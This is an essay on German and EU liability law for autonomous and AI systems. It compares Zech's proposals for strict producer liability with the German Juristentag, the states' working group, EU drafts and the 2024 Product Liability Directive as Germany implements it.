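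The higher level is strict liability, modeled on § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, for systems whose operation is about as dangerous to people and property as that of cars or aircraft (no. 13b). It would apply to both business and consumer operators (no. 14c). Separate rules for particular sectors would again take account of autonomy and risk (no. 15b).

The congress differs most clearly from Zech on consumers. Suppose a consumer buys a heavy autonomous snow-clearing machine, and the legislature classes such machines as being as dangerous as cars. If the machine runs over a neighbour's foot, the consumer would owe damages under the congress's proposal even after following every instruction. Under Zech's proposal, the neighbour would have a strict liability claim against the producer but not against the consumer. The congress would hold the owner of a small robotic mower liable only for presumed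 fault, which is still stricter than ordinary fault liability because the owner has to prove that they took care.

The congress published no reasons for its resolutions, but the comparison with cars suggests one. Private car owners are strictly liable too, and a pedestrian's injury is no less serious because the car belongs to a family. The owner is also usually easier to find than the manufacturer. Zech's doubts about insuring so many consumer systems carry less weight here, because the congress wanted to include only systems about as dangerous as cars and aircraft. If such systems became common in private homes, though, the number of policies would grow, and consumers would pay for a risk they can hardly influence.

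A few months later, traffic lawyers discussed shifting liability from owners to producers. The Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a congress on traffic law, published theses for its January 2023 meeting, according to which product defects will become a leading cause of accidents. Under the theses, product liability could replace the keeper's liability in the distant future, when autonomous cars dominate the roads and accidents have become so rare that the danger no longer justifies holding the keeper liable. Victims must not find it harder to obtain damages than they do today. This condition would be hard to meet if victims had to prove a defect. Liability without a defect, which Zech proposes, would meet it more easily, and he would not wait for accidents to become rare.

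### A danger, or a problem of proof?

Germany's federal states disagreed with the congress. In March 2023 their working group "Digitaler Neustart" ("digital new start") examined Zech's report and the resolutions, and kept its 2019 position. It saw no need for strict liability for AI systems in general, and no need at all to hold producers strictly liable when their product has no defect.

The group argues that strict liability requires a special danger, meaning that harm is particularly likely or severe. Opacity, learning and connectivity mostly make it harder to find out who caused an accident. They are not evidence that a machine injures more people, and an autonomous system may well make fewer mistakes than a person in the same job. If the problem is proof, the legislature should change the rules of evidence. Courts can deal with autonomy through duties to program, train, maintain and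 monitor systems carefully.

This fits some of Zech's own concerns. He thinks a learning system can be defective, for example if its programmer lets it keep learning in traffic without proper limits, or if a connected system lacks protection against attacks. But the victim has to prove that the defect existed when the product reached the market, which is hardly possible if the machine has been learning ever since. Presuming that the defect existed at that time would solve much of this problem.

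A presumption of defect or breach would not help where there was neither. If a care robot's producer and the care home can both prove that they did everything the law requires, they rebut the presumption, and the injured patient still bears the loss. Zech's argument about activity addresses this remaining harm, and it holds even if everyone knows exactly what happened. To answer it, the group has to argue that the remaining harm is too small to justify an exception to fault liability. That may be true of many robots, but somebody has to show it for each kind, and for new machines the evidence may not exist yet.

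The group argues against producer liability on the ground that the user decides whether, where and how much to run a system and continues to benefit from it, while the producer profits only from the sale. If a cleaning robot causes an expected harm of €1 per hour of use, a company that runs it for 3,000 hours a year causes thirty times as much expected harm as a family that runs it for 100. A producer that is liable for all the harm can add the average cost to the price, but if the company and the family pay the same price, the company has no reason to run the robot less. Zech's proposal addresses this objection for companies whose main business is running such systems, because he would make them strictly liable as well. The objection still holds for other heavy users unless the producer charges by the hour.

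The group also considers such liability incalculable for producers and perhaps uninsurable, and warns that it could keep new technology off the market. Finally, it calls the idea alien to German law because no existing statute makes a producer liable in this way, not even for aircraft or medicines. The medicines example only partly supports this claim. The group is right that the liability introduced after Contergan does not cover every injury, because it requires harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable, a condition that resembles a defect. But this liability already covers development risks, which is a large part of what Zech wants.

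The group is less opposed to strict liability for operators, who control the source of danger, but in 2023 it saw no system that needed a new statute. Keepers of self-driving cars and autonomous drones are already strictly liable. For medical machines, the group thought doctors' duty to inform patients about the risks was enough. This conclusion seems hasty, because informed patients still bear the loss if the machine injures them without anyone's fault, and they may have had little choice about the treatment.

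The group's best evidence is the list of systems in an early version of the European Parliament's draft, from April 2020: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and cleaning machines for public places. The group replied that the first two already fall under strict liability, that "autonomous robots" is far too vague, and that the dangers of the other two are doubtful. Supporters of Zech's second stage, strict liability for a defined set of systems, need a better list. It might include care robots that lift patients, but the case for including them would depend on accident figures or on Zech's view that the lack of figures is itself a reason for strict liability.

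The group says its conclusion does not contradict the Juristentag, because the congress also wanted rules for particular systems rather than a general clause. This is fair for operators, where the two differ mainly over whether any system needs such a rule yet, but they do conflict on producers, because the congress recommended holding them liable even without a defect and the group rejects this.

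The states' justice ministers sided with the group when they met in Berlin on 25 and 26 May 2023. In their resolution on the report, the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ zum Themenkomplex „Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz“* (2023), they welcomed that the European Commission's 2022 drafts contained no new strict liability. They thought the product liability draft went very far in easing the burden of proof, because it did so for all products, not just AI. They asked the federal justice minister to press the group's demands in the negotiations in Brussels.

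## Zech's proposals and EU liability law

The justice ministers looked to the EU because its institutions had been working on liability for AI since 2017. Zech took part in that debate, and some of the resulting texts resemble his proposals. But other lawyers were proposing similar rules then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone took an idea from him.

### Two chapters and a Commission official

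Zech's clearest link to the EU debate is a series of conferences in Münster on EU law and the digital economy. The fourth, in April 2018, dealt with robotics and the Internet of Things. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) published its papers as *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. Dirk Staudenmayer headed the contract law unit in the European Commission's justice department. Zech's chapter, "Liability for Autonomous Systems: Tackling Specific Risks of Modern IT", covers robotics, learning and connectivity, which he later discussed at length in his Juristentag report.

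The editors' introduction cites Zech in two footnotes. One lists his 2013 article and his chapter among works on whether the legislature should develop product liability further for the digital age. The other cites his chapter on the point that learning systems are "black boxes" that even their operators cannot predict. A third footnote, on strict liability for operators and users, gives the title of Zech's chapter but the author and page numbers of Wagner's. This looks like a mix-up, so the footnote should not be counted as support from Zech.

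So a Commission official knew Zech's work years before the Commission presented its drafts in 2022. But the introduction expresses only the editors' personal opinion, and its emphasis differs from Zech's. The editors thought that adjusting familiar kinds of liability sector by sector would probably be enough. Their argument for strict liability concerns the operator, who creates the added risk by running the system and benefits from it, whereas Zech puts producers first.

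Lohsse, Schulze and colleagues again included a chapter by Zech in their 2023 volume on the Commission's drafts. "Liability for AI: Complexity problems" is about eight pages long and appears in the part on causation, fault and the burden of proof. The Commission had already published its drafts, so the chapter can at most have influenced the negotiations that followed.

Showing that Zech changed an EU text would take further evidence, such as a reference to him in the papers accompanying a draft, or a provision that only he had proposed. Such a provision will probably be hard to find, judging by the footnotes to his 2021 article, where he also cites Gerald Spindler on the three technological developments, Wagner on making producers primarily liable and Georg Borges on insurance. All three wrote chapters in the 2019 volume. When the Commission named connectivity, autonomy and dependence on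 data as features of AI and robotics in a February 2020 report, Zech noted this in a footnote without claiming credit.

### The expert group and the Parliament's draft

In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies. One branch examined the 1985 Product Liability Directive and the other examined liability as a whole. The second branch published its report in November 2019, before Zech's Juristentag report. It recommended strict liability for technologies that are operated outside private surroundings and can typically cause significant harm. Liability would fall on the operator, the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. If there were several operators, the one with the most control would be liable.

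Suppose a shop buys a delivery robot and decides when to send it out, while the company that built the robot supplies the maps and updates its route planning every night. The shop is the frontend operator and the builder is the backend operator. If the shop can do little more than press a start button, the builder has more control and would be strictly liable under the expert group's approach. The more automated the robot, the closer this approach comes to Zech's result.

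Zech and the expert group differ over a company that builds and sells the robot and then has nothing more to do with it. Such a company is not a backend operator, so the group would hold it liable only for defects, while Zech would make it strictly liable if the robot belongs to a high-risk class. The group was fairly strict about defects, though. It wanted to hold producers liable for defects that arise after the sale as long as they control the updates, and to abolish the defence for development risks.

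The group seems to have influenced Zech rather than the reverse, at least on terminology. His 2021 article takes the distinction between frontend and backend operators from the group's report. His earlier work already contains the idea that liability should follow control, but the group could have found that idea in many other places.

The European Parliament followed the group's approach in its draft regulation of October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable except in cases of force majeure, such as an exceptional natural disaster. They would need insurance, and the draft limited their liability to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. The Juristentag chose a similar combination two years later.

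Zech asks for clear conditions, a list of systems and a maximum amount. His main criticism is that producers might fall outside the regulation. The draft's definition of "operator" included backend operators only if their liability was not already covered by the Product Liability Directive. Zech points out that "already covered" could mean two things.

Suppose a company builds a care robot for a nursing home, keeps updating it and supplies its data. The robot breaks a patient's arm although it has no defect. On one reading, the Product Liability Directive covers the company because it is a producer, so the regulation does not apply. The company then owes nothing because product liability requires a defect. On the other reading, the regulation applies unless product liability covers this particular injury. It does not, so the company would be strictly liable under the regulation.

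The draft's rule on overlaps supports the first reading. The Product Liability Directive applied to a backend operator who was also a producer, but the regulation applied to a producer who was the system's only operator. A company that built self-driving taxis and ran them itself would therefore be strictly liable. If it sold the same taxis to a fleet company and kept updating them, it would be liable only for defects. Zech's objection seems right, because the company controls the taxis' software equally well in both cases.

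The Parliament also wanted product liability to treat developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators as producers. That would have helped victims of defective software, but it could have left fewer backend operators strictly liable. Zech suggested a simpler solution: considering strict liability within product liability law for producers of clearly defined high-risk systems.

### The proposal the Commission withdrew

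The Parliament could ask for legislation but could not formally propose it, and the Commission did not take up the Parliament's proposal for strict liability. In September 2022 the Commission presented drafts of a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The latter dealt with fault-based liability, mainly with questions of proof.

Suppose a nursing home ignores the instructions for supervising a high-risk care robot, and the robot drops a patient. The patient would normally have to prove that proper supervision would have prevented the fall, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the robot let go. Under the draft, a court could order the home or the robot's provider to disclose evidence. If either refused, the court could presume that the refusing party had breached the relevant duty of care. The court could also presume that the poor supervision caused the robot's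 behaviour, if this was reasonably likely. The home could rebut both presumptions.

A home that had supervised the robot properly would still owe nothing. The draft therefore made claims easier to prove, as the German states' working group wanted, but did not address accidents that happen even when everyone is careful. The Commission postponed that question, planning to examine five years after the deadline for national legislation whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and required to have insurance.

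In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal also ended the planned examination of strict liability and left the EU without a Commission proposal specifically on AI liability. It is weak evidence about the merits of Zech's proposals, since the member states and the Parliament had failed to agree on a much milder measure.

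### The 2024 directive and the new German Act

The other draft became the new Product Liability Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to implement it. The German government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), to the Bundestag in February 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the vote, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the Bundestag had adopted the Act that week. The new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

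Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or through the cloud. The exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that sells only the control software for a care robot can therefore be liable for the software's defects, as can the company that builds the robot around it. The 1985 directive covered movable objects and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether a program on its own could be a product.

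The bill also treats a producer as keeping control of a product after the sale if it can still supply updates. The producer may then be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one that safety requires. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety.

A similar rule applies to customers who change a product. If a hospital retrains a diagnostic system in a way its producer neither agreed to nor allowed for, and this creates a new danger, the hospital can become the producer of the altered system. The original producer would normally remain liable if it had designed the system for such training. Zech also asks who trained a system and who could influence the result. But the expert group had already linked producers' liability to their control over updates, so the resemblance is better explained by a common idea than by his influence.

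#### What a victim has to prove

Zech criticised the 1985 directive for requiring victims to prove the defect, which the new law makes considerably easier. Suppose a care robot breaks a patient's arm, and the patient sues the producer and presents a video that makes the claim plausible. The court can then order the producer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot violated a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

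Even with the logs, the patient may be unable to explain what went wrong inside a neural network. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the injury, where either point is hard to prove. The producer can still try to prove the opposite.

In 2021, Zech suggested that transparency duties could complement liability by helping victims with proof. He also saw a conflict with intellectual property and thought that disclosure to public authorities alone might resolve it. Under the bill, the evidence goes to the other party, but the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can classify trade secrets as confidential. In a statement to the Bundestag on the bill, Wagner called for an in camera procedure, in which the court can examine secret material without showing it to the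 other side.

The German federal government estimated that disclosure would cost companies about €26,000 a year in total and state courts about €35,000. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of industry and commerce, objected that the bill's rules on proof went further than the directive required and would cause disproportionate bureaucracy. If the government's figures are right, this objection looks exaggerated, but such low figures also imply that very few victims will obtain disclosure orders.

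#### Unknown dangers and faulty data

Producers can still plead development risk under § 9 of the bill, but if they can update the product, the relevant time is no longer the day of the sale. Suppose a company sells a care robot in 2027. Researchers discover in 2029 that its sensors overlook certain fabrics, and the robot injures a patient in 2030. The company cannot argue that nobody knew about the problem in 2027, because it could have supplied an update after the discovery. If the researchers discover the problem only after the accident, the defence succeeds and the patient bears the loss.

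The directive lets member states exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. The German bill keeps the existing exclusion for genetic engineering but adds none for AI. Removing the defence for learning robots would have been a modest step towards Zech's position, since liability would still have depended on a defect.

For connected systems, the new law partly solves the problem of the taxi that hits a cyclist because of a false traffic report. The government's explanatory notes discuss a similar case, in which a navigation service fails and an autonomous car causes an accident. If the service is defective and the car's producer agreed to connect it, both the producer and the service provider are liable. The insurer that paid the victim can then try to recover its money from them. This gives the provider a financial reason to avoid mistakes, an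 incentive Zech had found missing.

However, the rule covers only services without which the product cannot perform one of its functions, so an optional source of traffic reports might not count. Someone also has to identify the service that failed, and Wagner noted that the bill creates no right to disclosure from third parties. Zech's accident insurance is meant for cases where nobody can identify the failed service, and the new law provides no substitute for it.

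#### The defect requirement

The new directive does not resolve Zech's basic criticism that product liability is really fault liability because it requires a defect. A delivery robot that is as safe as people may expect will still cause some accidents, and its producer pays nothing for them. Yet the directive's second recital describes no-fault liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

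For learning machines, the courts could still narrow this gap. According to another recital, a producer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. A judge who took this literally could treat almost any harmful learned behaviour as a defect. This would give victims much of the protection Zech wants for them, but it probably wouldn't give firms the legal certainty he wants, because they would have to wait for the courts to decide what counts as a defect. The bill also drops the old ceiling on a producer's total liability for personal injuries, whereas Zech wants a maximum amount.

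Germany could probably adopt Zech's proposal. The directive does not allow member states to make liability for defective products stricter in general, but it lets them create liability on other grounds. A statute that made the producers of certain robots liable even without a defect would arguably rest on such grounds. A court might object that the statute evades the directive, especially if it covered a large share of products. A statute limited to a short list of high-risk systems, which Zech prefers, would be easier to defend.

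The Commission must review the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. It must report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether producers can obtain insurance, which would help to test Zech's assumption that stricter liability is insurable. The first review may come too early to provide much evidence about robots, because products that reached the market by 8 December 2026 stay under the old law. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union clarified this date in its *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). If a care robot sold in November 2026 injured a patient in 2030, the patient would still have to rely on the 1989 Act.
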